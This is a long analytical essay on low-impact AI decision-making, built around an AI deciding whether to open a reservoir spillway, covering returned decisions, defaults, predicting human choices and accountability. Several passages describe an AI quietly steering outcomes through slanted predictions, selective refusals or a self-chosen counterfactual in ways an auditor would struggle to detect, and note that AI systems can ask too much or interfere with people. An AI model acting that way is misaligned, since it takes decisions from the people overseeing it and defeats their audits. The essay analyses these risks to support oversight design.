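Some people keep handing their choices to an AI. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In one pattern it found, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent the AI's text with little or no change, and came straight back for the next message. Some later regretted it and said the messages hadn't really been theirs.

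Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations contained a severe case of someone outsourcing decisions that depend on their values. Milder problems were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% for software development. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a user later had regrets or handed over similar decisions every week. They consider their figures for actual harm a probable minimum.

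Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. The paper suggests that this could be a weakness of training on short-term preferences, or could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. In either case, a developer who trains an AI on its users' ratings may gradually teach it to stop handing decisions back, because the boards that most want to be rid of a decision would give the AI low ratings for returning it.

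### Too many questions

Almost any action involves a tradeoff, so an AI that handed back every decision with one would hand back nearly all of them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot too uncertain about what the human wants will have a strong incentive to ask but will be too inefficient to be useful. In Pochampally's benchmark, the models held back in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where most human judges would have acted, so they sometimes ask too much as well as too little.

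Asking too many questions also leads people to approve requests carelessly. If the AI consults the board about forty routine gate adjustments a night, the members will soon approve them without reading, and they may approve a request to flood the farmland the same way.

The board can avoid this by listing the decisions that must come back to it, such as any release above a certain volume, and leaving the rest to the AI under standing instructions. The list has to describe the decisions themselves, because if the AI judged which choices were important enough to return, it could classify a choice as routine whenever it expected the board to disagree.

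### Who answers for a returned decision

A bare return is the only form of return that leaves the board's position as it would be without the AI. The board still passes all three accountability tests, because its members choose, they have to find their own reasons, and the farmers or townspeople can hold them to account for the result.

When the AI provides information, the board members still make the choice and can explain it, though part of their explanation will be that the AI reported a crack. If there turns out to be no crack, the board is accountable for relying on the report, and whoever supplied or maintained the system is accountable for the false reading. An inquiry would need a record of what the AI sent and what it left out, because checking the report for errors would not reveal a slanted selection of true facts.

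A recommendation makes the reasons test harder to pass. A member who rejects the AI's advice has to say why, and so does one who accepts it after thinking it through. A member who just typed "yes" can say only that the AI recommended it. The board has then formally made the choice, and can suffer for it, but can't explain why the fields had to flood. If one junior member was on duty to confirm the AI's proposals, that member is in the moral crumple zone. The AI's recommendation could then count as the decision itself under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

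The board's responsibility becomes clearer when it repeatedly hands over the decision. A board that does so once may have misunderstood what the AI was for. If the AI has returned the choice three times, with a warning that the spillway will stay closed unless somebody votes, the members know what they are declining to do, and their logged replies will show that they knew.

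## Using a default set in advance

An AI that uses a default doesn't weigh the case in front of it. A default may require the AI to move the gates, while a refusal leaves them where they are.

### Three kinds of default

The simplest default is to keep things as they are. At the reservoir this seems to mean leaving the spillway closed, which gives an impact of 0.7 and an influence of 0 bits, the same as an ignored refusal. But the rain is raising the water level, so keeping the level as it is would mean opening the spillway. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested an agent with a penalty for any departure from its starting state. The agent immediately broke a moving toy train to keep the train where it was. People who choose this default therefore have to specify what the AI should leave unchanged.

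A second default is a rule that people declared beforehand. If the board's rule is "open", the impact is 0.3 and the influence is again 0 bits. A rule with a condition can have less impact. Suppose, as before, that the board would open the spillway exactly when heavy rain is forecast. The rule "open if heavy rain is forecast" then gives the same result as the vote, so the impact is 0. But the forecast has to come from the weather service. If the rule is "open if the risk is serious", the AI must judge what is serious, and its leaning can affect the answer.

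The third default is to take whichever option is easiest to undo.

| Default | What the AI does | Impact | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gates as they are | Leaves the spillway closed | 0.7 | 0 bits |
| Follow the rule "open" | Opens the spillway | 0.3 | 0 bits |
| Follow the rule "open if heavy rain is forecast" | Opens it on rainy nights | 0, if the board would have done the same | 0 bits |
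| Take the option that is easiest to undo | Depends on the AI's assessment | 0.3 or 0.7 | Up to 1 bit |

### What counts as easy to undo

While the dam holds, keeping the spillway closed is easier to undo than opening it, because the board can still open it an hour later but nobody can put the released water back. If the dam fails overnight, however, keeping it closed will have been the less reversible choice, since the farmers could have replanted the spring after a release. To apply this default, the AI has to estimate the chance of failure and decide whether a recovery that takes a year still counts as undoing the damage, and it would need much the same judgements to make the decision itself.

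Suppose that on half of all nights any engineer would agree that "closed" is easier to undo, and that on the other half the question is unclear enough for the AI to choose the option it prefers. The spillway then opens with probability 0.5 if the AI prefers to open it and never if the AI prefers to keep it closed, so the AI has 0.31 bits of influence. It could also defend each choice as the one that is easier to undo.

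Reversibility is a crude criterion even without this problem, because it gives an agent that has already done one irreversible thing no further reason to be careful, as with the broken vases. In the 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for being able to return to its starting state, but it had to collect coins that disappeared when picked up, which made returning impossible. It shoved boxes against walls as often as an agent without that reward. Both options at the reservoir may have permanent effects, so a yes-or-no test of reversibility may not distinguish between them.

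The board could decide in advance which option counts as easiest to undo, so that the AI wouldn't have to judge. But that would turn the third default into a declared rule.

### The power of whoever sets the fallback

When people hand a decision to the AI, whoever set its default has decided the outcome, such as an engineer who programmed it to open every spillway. A default can also shape decisions in which it never takes effect.

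*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote on public spending. An official, the agenda-setter, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The official wants the largest budget possible and knows what the voters want. She therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback, and the worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger that budget can be.

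The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose an engineer wants to release as much water as possible, while the board wants to release exactly 30 cubic metres a second. Treat the board as a single voter that considers a release that is too high as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. The engineer proposes a figure, and if the board rejects it, the fallback applies.

| Fallback if the board says no | Largest release the board will accept | Excess over what the board wants |
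|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the fallback is 0, refusing leaves the board with 30 less than it wants, so it will accept up to 30 more than it wants. For any fallback f up to 30, the engineer gets 60 − f. Above 30, she gets only the fallback, because the board would reject anything larger. In the first three rows, the fallback determines the result even though it is never used.

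The table also shows a result that Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse: voters can be better off when the official may spend some money without asking them. The board ends up with 10 too much if the engineer may release 20 on her own authority, but 30 too much if she needs approval for any release, because the alternative to her plan is then no release at all.

A change in Oregon law in 1987 provided a test. Before then, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Two of the three had devised the model they were testing, but the change in the law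 gave them a better test than comparing districts would have.

A low-impact AI with a known default can become the fallback in an argument between people. For example, an engineer can tell a board to accept her plan or leave the decision to the AI, which will keep the water gates shut. The seemingly cautious default of "closed" gives her more bargaining power if the board badly wants some water released. This happens even though the AI's influence is 0 bits throughout and it may never operate the gates. If the same supplier sets the default and drafts the proposals, it controls both the plan offered to the board and the alternative.

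### How firmly people stay with defaults

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, people reject a fallback whenever they prefer the proposal, but real people often stay with a default they would not have picked. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) begins with the best-known case, a comparison of organ donation in European countries by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. Consent rates were mostly in the high nineties, in percent, where people counted as donors unless they objected, and below 30% where they had to sign up.

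Countries differ in many ways besides their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. The share who agreed to be donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The default of not donating seems to have held back many people who would have agreed if asked. But a gap in consent doesn't produce an equal gap in transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of donation policy, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses the hospital infrastructure needed to recover organs.

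Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people. For choices between two options, making an option the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, with 46 showing a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showing no clear effect and two showing the reverse. Defaults worked better when people read them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An AI that announces its default may therefore be giving advice without meaning to, and it would help to add who set the default and when.

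*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found in four experiments that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. A board that hears the default shortly before its deadline is probably more likely to let it stand than one that hears it hours earlier.

These studies mostly concern individuals deciding about their own money or health, so the size of the effect on a board is a guess. Suppose the average effect carried over, and the board opened the spillway with probability 0.835 under a default of "open" and 0.565 under a default of "closed". An AI that picked the default to suit its leaning would have only 0.06 bits of influence if the board voted, but 1 bit if it didn't. The default has to be fixed before the AI knows which way it leans, mainly because on some nights the board won't vote.

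### The case for leaving things as they are

Shah and colleagues give the best argument for the status quo as a default. When a robot starts work in a place where people live, they have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so she was probably taking care not to break it. Shah and colleagues think inaction appeals to designers of low-impact agents because an action is more likely than inaction to spoil a state that people have already improved.

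Their own algorithm does more than leave things alone. It considers many possible sets of preferences and adopts the one that would have been most likely to lead Alice to leave the room in its present state. In one test, the robot received no instructions but saw two apples in a basket that had once been empty, so it picked more. In another, it saw that a battery had gone and that a toy train was still running, and it inferred that it could use the other battery to keep the train going. Two agents with impact penalties failed both the apple test and the harder version of the battery test. The argument therefore gives more support to inferring people's preferences from the state of the world than to preserving that state.

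The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have gone. The robot could infer nothing about her wishes from finding it intact there, and walked straight through it. The tests were also small and relied on assumptions that Shah and colleagues call unrealistic, such as that the robot already knows how its world works.

The closed spillway on a stormy night resembles the distant vase, because nobody has yet had the chance to respond to tonight's rain. People closed the gates in ordinary weather, which is evidence about what they want in those conditions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a later paper, treats the state in which a robot starts as a kind of human choice, but a board can hardly have chosen closed gates for a storm that hadn't arrived. Even when people have acted, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences, because people may hold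 false beliefs or have biases, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes. The gates might be closed because the board wanted them closed, or because it misread a gauge.

### The reversal test

People also prefer the status quo for bad reasons. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep what they had and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service. Some of these customers may have adapted to their service, but it's hard to believe that the two groups wanted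 such different things to begin with.

When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, Bostrom and Ord propose asking whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If the person thinks so, they should explain why the present value is better than the values on either side. Most values of a quantity are not, and someone who can't give a reason may simply be attached to what exists. Bostrom and Ord applied this check to human intelligence. Many people think that raising it would have bad consequences, and nearly all of them would presumably object to lowering it too.

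At the reservoir, the quantity could be the water level. A board that objects to lowering the level by a metre would surely also object to raising it by a metre. It then has to explain why the current level, which happens to result from today's rain, is the best one.

The board may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that the harm of making a change can outweigh its benefit, even if the new state would be better in itself, and lowering the water means flooding the fields. They also accept an appeal to risk if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. They add a second test to deal with the harm of making a change. In their example, a poison in the water supply dulls everyone's mind, and people take a treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison fades, and everyone will become cleverer unless somebody acts. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent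 this, so the objection to greater intelligence can't have been to the result itself.

Similarly, suppose the spillway gates would open by themselves at midnight unless someone stopped them. If the board would let them open in that case but would leave them shut in the real one, it is choosing differently even though the options are the same in both cases, flooded fields or a risk to the town. It would need a further reason, such as a moral difference between causing a flood and allowing one.

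The test is an objection to claims that the present state is *better*. It is weaker against an AI following the default "closed", because the AI makes no such claim. The person who chose that default for the AI does have to defend it.

### How a default works inside an agent

So far the default has been an instruction about one decision, but Krakovna and colleagues build one into the agent's reward. The agent receives its normal reward plus a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks later. Nobody knows what those tasks will be, so the bonus covers one possible task for every state the agent might be asked to reach. If the agent breaks a vase, it loses the bonus for every task that requires an intact vase.

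The bonus alone gives the agent a new motive to take away the hungry person's sushi, because eating it makes all future sushi tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning a departure from the default for any purpose except the agent's own task. To prevent it, they add a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent compares itself with an imaginary copy that has followed the baseline policy from the start, and it gets credit for a future task only if the copy could have done it too. When every action has a certain result, the bonus for each task is proportional to

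γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task, n′ is the number the copy would need, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes slower completion worth less.

If γ is 0.9 and the copy could put flowers in the vase in three steps, the agent's credit for that task is at most 0.9³, or about 0.73. Standing closer to the vase doesn't raise this limit, and breaking the vase cuts the credit to zero. The copy has let the person eat the sushi, so it can never complete a task that needs it. The agent gets no credit for that task whatever it does, so it gains nothing by taking the food.

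Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a predictable world, no policy earns more of this bonus than the baseline policy. In their sushi test, the agent interfered every time without a baseline policy and never with one. When a neural network estimated the bonus, which is more practical in larger worlds, adding a baseline policy reduced the average number of interferences per run from 0.64 to 0.05.

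The same filter causes a problem at the reservoir. Suppose the dam will certainly fail if the spillway stays closed. If the default is "closed", the town is destroyed in the copy's world, so every task that needs a town drops out of the calculation and the bonus gives the AI no reason to save it. If the default is "open", tasks that need irrigated fields drop out instead. The choice of baseline policy therefore determines which losses the AI will overlook.

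Krakovna and colleagues defend this by saying that the agent doesn't cause what happens by default, so those outcomes are not its side effects. That seems right when the outcome is what happens to a stranger's lunch, but it is less convincing when the board has stopped watching the dam because it handed the decision to the AI.

Another difficulty is that the dam would probably, but not certainly, hold. In the paper's example, a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither prevent that accident nor break the vase itself when the person would have left it intact. It would therefore have to know whether the person was going to knock over the vase that time, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how it could know this outside a simulation.

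Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts have designed to be safe. For a dam, this might be a schedule that sets the size of the release according to the water level. They warn that such a policy takes a long time to write and that experts can't always produce one.

### Who answers for an old rule

A declared rule returns responsibility to the people who adopted it. If the board voted in the spring for "open if heavy rain is forecast", its members made the choice, though they made it for all such nights at once. They can explain the rule, and the farmers can hold them accountable for it. The spring meeting may even have been a better time to decide than midnight, since the farmers could attend and object before anyone knew which storm would flood them.

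The reasons test becomes harder when the rule applies to a case the board didn't foresee. Suppose a campsite has opened on the farmland since the spring. The members can say why they were willing to flood empty fields, but they have no reason for flooding tents because they never considered it. The AI can't solve this by making exceptions when it thinks the rule no longer fits. If its exceptions followed its own leaning, it would have a full bit of influence, as it can through selective refusal. The board has to write the exceptions too, in terms that an instrument or a person on duty can check.

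The people who set a default may also be gone by the time it is used. According to Romer and Rosenthal, Oregon let a school district raise, without a vote, an amount based on its 1916 spending plus 6% for each year since. In 1978 this formula still set the fallback for districts whose needs had changed completely, and the people who wrote it were probably no longer available to explain it. A board's current members can answer for keeping an old rule only if they know they have it.

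The other two defaults do worse on the choice test. If the AI keeps the gates closed because they were already closed, it may be that no one ever decided they should be closed during a storm. The farmers and townspeople can question only the people who told the AI to preserve the status quo. If the AI picks the option it considers easiest to undo, no person has chosen between the fields and the town, just as if the AI had openly made the decision itself.

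A board could make its rule expire every year, so that current members have to adopt it again under their own names. But Romer and Rosenthal argued that requiring public programmes to be justified from zero could strengthen the agencies that draft the budgets, because rejecting a proposal would leave a programme with no funding. If a spillway rule lapsed with no other rule to replace it, whoever drafted the next one would gain the same advantage. The board would do better to keep last year's rule in force until it votes for a replacement, and to record each year which members voted to keep it.

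## Choosing what the humans would have chosen

When a hospital patient can no longer make decisions, a relative usually has to decide as the patient would have, whatever the relative would prefer. This is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the relative should decide the same way.

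At the reservoir, the AI would first pick a counterfactual, an imagined situation in which people make the decision themselves. It would then predict their decision and act on that prediction. If the counterfactual is the board's own vote and the prediction is perfect, the AI has no impact, because that vote is also the baseline, and the AI's own leaning has no influence.

### Turning a prediction into an action

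Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the board would open the spillway with probability 0.7. If the AI takes the most likely choice and opens the spillway, its impact is 0.3. If it instead samples, using a random number to open the spillway with probability 0.7, its impact is 0.

Sampling has a drawback if the members already know how they would vote and the 0.7 only reflects what the AI doesn't know about them. Taking the most likely choice then matches the board on 70% of nights, while sampling matches it on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. A designer who scores the AI on how often it agrees with the board will therefore prefer the most likely choice. But across a thousand such nights, that AI floods the fields every time, whereas the board would have spared them about 300 times. This conflict disappears as the AI learns more. If it finds out that the board votes according to the rain forecast,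 its prediction moves close to 0 or 1, and the two rules almost always give the same answer.

The choice of rule also matters if the prediction isn't honest. Suppose the AI shades its estimate by ten percentage points towards the option it favours:

| True chance that the board would open | Rule | Chance of opening if the AI leans that way | Chance of opening if it leans towards closed | Influence |
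|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Sample | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.7 | Take the likeliest choice | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.55 | Sample | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.55 | Take the likeliest choice | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

If the AI samples its choice, a small distortion has a small effect on any board's decision. If it takes the most likely choice instead, the same distortion has no effect when the board has a clear majority, but decides the outcome when the board is nearly split.

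The 0.03 bits would be hard to detect. An auditor who only counted how often the spillway opened would find nothing wrong, because 0.8 and 0.6 average to the correct 0.7 if the AI leans each way equally often. Even with a record of which way the AI leaned each night, the auditor would need about 130 nights to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Which people, and what they know

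The board may not want the AI to imitate the choice it would have made without any AI, though that is the obvious counterfactual. Suppose again that the AI knows of a crack in the dam, and that learning of it would raise the board's chance of opening the spillway to 0.9. The members would surely want the AI to take the crack into account. Imitating the board as it would vote if it knew of the crack has an impact of 0.2, the same as reporting the crack and letting the board vote.

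The AI has only seen the actual board vote, so it has to predict how the better-informed board it imagines would vote. It must judge which facts the members would have learned and how each fact would have affected their votes. The more it improves on the real members, the less evidence anyone has about what the imagined ones would do. Adding up predictions for each member would also miss how they might have changed one another's minds in discussion.

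People's preferences also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A prediction that matches what a patient wanted last year might therefore be wrong about what she would want now. Likewise, a board might vote differently at midnight than it would have at eight in the evening.

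An AI that may choose its own counterfactual can steer the result without making a false prediction. Suppose the chair would open the spillway with probability 0.9 and the treasurer with probability 0.4. If the AI imitates the chair when the AI favours opening and the treasurer when it doesn't, it has 0.21 bits of influence over the decision. The board therefore has to specify in advance whom the AI should imitate and what it should assume they know.

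### When the people would not have chosen either

The board might have decided without a vote. If it would have tossed a coin, the AI can toss one too, and its impact is still 0. If it would have asked its senior engineer, the AI has to predict her answer, and if she would have phoned a colleague, the AI has to predict the colleague's. Each referral makes the prediction less reliable, but the referrals normally end with someone who decides.

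It could also lead back to the AI, since the board did hand over the decision tonight. Suppose that in the counterfactual the board hands the decision to the AI with probability h, and otherwise votes and opens the spillway with probability 0.7. If p is the probability that the AI should open it, then

p = 0.7(1 − h) + hp

For any h below 1, the solution is p = 0.7. If h is 1, the equation becomes p = p, which every number satisfies. A board that is certain to answer "you decide" gives the AI no choice to imitate, and an AI that then follows its own leaning has a full bit of influence.

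Designers can break the circle by removing the AI from the counterfactual, but they then have to say what replaces it. A board that had never owned this AI might have bought one from a rival company, in which case the low-impact AI would imitate the rival's AI. If the designers remove every AI, the board might have hired another engineer or met earlier in the day. Or it might have put the matter off until the deadline passed, in which case the AI would have to leave the spillway closed.

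### Whose attitude to risk

People who agree about the facts and the value of each outcome may still choose differently, because some are more willing to take risks. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should adopt. It could act for its user, who would otherwise have faced the choice, or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once.

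In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident would save more lives on average (1.5 against 1), but many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If a designer must set one rule for a hundred such choices, however, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. For the designer, insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonably cautious.

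The same thing can happen with spillways. Suppose that opening a spillway floods fields and does 1 unit of damage, while leaving it closed carries a 0.5% chance of a dam failure that does 100 units. Leaving it closed does only 0.5 units of damage on average, but a cautious board would open it to rule out the disaster. A supplier with a thousand reservoirs would see the choice differently. Opening every spillway does 1,000 units of damage. Leaving them all closed leads to about five dam failures and 500 units of damage on average, with only about a 1.4% chance of more than 1,000 units. The 1.4% figure assumes that the dams fail independently, which is doubtful if one storm hits many of them.

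An AI meant to choose what the board would have chosen has to adopt the board's caution. The supplier's rule would close gates that the boards would mostly have opened, with an impact of 0.7 at each reservoir. Thoma points out that deferring to users will almost certainly lead to worse results across many cases. But she also warns that following the designer's view would bring central control to areas where people used to decide for themselves.

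Standard AI design makes this kind of imitation harder because designers usually aim for an agent that maximises its average score, which leaves no room for caution beyond what the scores already reflect. An AI that assumed boards reason this way would mispredict their decisions even if it knew exactly how they valued the fields and the town. Human proxies may make a similar mistake. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that people who choose wrongly for a partner may understand the partner's wishes but have a different attitude to risk.

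Thoma mentions that if the AI doesn't know the board's attitude, it could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. At the reservoir that probably means opening the spillway, but then the AI is applying a default instead of predicting what the board would choose.

### Predicting approval

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It doesn't pursue a goal by means she wouldn't endorse, so a mistake in setting it up should do less harm. For example, if the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent should act carelessly too, but it shouldn't start working against her.

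A board that used this method would need to give ratings that reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent is considering whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. The ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Similarly, if the board gave only ones and zeros, the AI would leave the spillway closed whenever the dam would probably hold.

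Long reflection could also leave the overseer with quite different priorities. Christiano worried about this, so he preferred to ask what the person would say after a few hours, which is still longer than most boards would spend deciding about a spillway.

Even with good ratings, the method doesn't suit a low-impact AI. Taking the highest-rated action is a version of taking the most likely choice, so the AI opens the spillway every time, even if opening it is rated only slightly higher than keeping it closed.

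### Learning by watching and asking

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that samples instead. It learns from a *demonstrator*, such as the board, and has no reward of its own. It starts with many possible models of how the demonstrator chooses, and gives more weight to those that fit the choices it has observed. At each decision, it finds the lowest probability that any of the best-supported models gives to each action. It takes each action with that probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

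Suppose three models remain, and they put the probability that the board would open the spillway at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The lowest probability of opening it is 0.6 and the lowest probability of keeping it closed is 0.2, so the agent opens it with probability 0.6, keeps it closed with probability 0.2 and asks the board with probability 0.2. If the board's true probability of opening it is 0.7, the spillway opens with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74, and the impact is 0.74 − 0.7 = 0.04. As long as one of the models is right, the impact cannot exceed the probability of asking.

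Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less and less often, and that its choices come to match the demonstrator's. They also prove that an event which would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the agent in charge. The last two results hold only while the true model stays among the best-supported ones. The probability that it always does is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight and α is the threshold for keeping a model. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the probability is at least 99%.

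With those figures and two possible actions, the proven limit on questions would let the agent ask about every one of nearly five quadrillion decisions. In practice it may need to ask far fewer. In a small simulation, the agent started with about half a million models and learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it averaged about 487 questions per run, asking about roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

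This agent avoids a fault in Cohen and Hutter's earlier reward-seeking agent, which ended up picking heads more than half the time even though its mentor flipped a fair coin. An agent with no reward for heads would learn to pick heads half the time.

But the proofs assume that one of the agent's models correctly describes how the demonstrator chooses, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Two of their results, including the one about unlikely events, also assume that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. A handover breaks that assumption, because the board stops watching the dam once it believes the AI is in charge. The agent would also have few examples to learn from, since the board might vote on the spillway only a few times a year.

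### How accurate the predictions are

Most of the evidence about substituted judgement comes from medicine. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, summarises their 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate than those who hadn't. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, and some of its studies did link earlier discussion to better predictions.

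Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Knowing the patient gave the surrogates no advantage in these scenarios, though they were probably easier than most.

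High accuracy can also hide a failure to recognise people who disagree with the majority. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

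Researchers have tried to replace the surrogate with software. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes Annette Rid and David Wendler's 2014 proposal for a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to link people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that a decision about a patient should follow from her own values, not from those of people who resemble her. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on material from the individual patient.

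In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that other researchers have since built a similar prototype using different machine-learning methods. It was up to 70.6% accurate, which is about as accurate as a relative. The paper also cites a study outside medicine in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

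In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their heart. The agent ran on GPT-4o and was given each person's values and their feedback from earlier rounds. In each of five scenarios, participants made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

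But in nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then switched to agree with it. The agent matched the original choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, though nobody could have known those answers beforehand. The study was too small to show whether the agent had learned much about individuals. The nine changes of mind are a further reason for an AI to withhold its recommendation until a board has taken a first vote.

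Researchers call a language model that imitates a particular person a digital twin. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions so that others could build and test twins, and their early analyses were promising. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses these data and measures accuracy and two kinds of correlation. The first measures whether, on a single question, the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The second measures whether a twin reproduces one person's pattern of answers across many questions.

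Both correlations would be useful at the reservoir. A twin that always gave the average board's answer could be fairly accurate, but the first correlation would show that it couldn't tell a cautious board from a bold one. The second would show whether the twin opened the spillway on the same nights as the board it was imitating.

None of these measures captures influence. Suppose an AI predicts the board's vote correctly 68% of the time, and its errors don't depend on which option it prefers. It opens the spillway with probability 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.57, so its impact is 0.13 and its influence is 0 bits. Suppose a second AI makes errors only in favour of the option it prefers. When it prefers opening, it opens the spillway every night and is right 70% of the time. When it prefers closed, it is right 68% of the time, and on the other 32% of nights it leaves the spillway closed when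 the board would have opened it. The two AIs are about equally accurate, but the second has 0.41 bits of influence.

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully confirm a prediction about a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, because even if she recovers, she may have changed. Predictions about a board are easier to test. On nights when the board does vote, the AI could record a sealed prediction beforehand, along with the option it leans towards itself, and an auditor could check whether its errors favour that option. The test would still not detect any difference between those nights and the ones when the board hands the decision over.

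### Whether a correct prediction has authority

If the prediction is right, the farmers lose their crop just as they would have after a vote. The arrangement still fails the choice test, because nobody voted and so no member decided to flood the fields.

The AI could list the reasons the board would probably have given, but no member has actually relied on them. If a member objects that she would have voted the other way, nobody can prove her wrong. Sampling has the least impact, but it gives the farmers a poorer explanation than taking the likeliest choice does. When the AI takes the likeliest choice, an inquiry can at least examine the majority it expected, whereas an AI that samples may have flooded the fields because a random number came out below 0.7.

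As for the consequences test, the farmers can hold the board to account for handing the decision to the AI, and the supplier for a faulty prediction if they can prove the fault. The members may also feel responsible for a decision the AI made in their name. Thoma considers it a real burden to feel responsible for an agent's choices without having controlled them.

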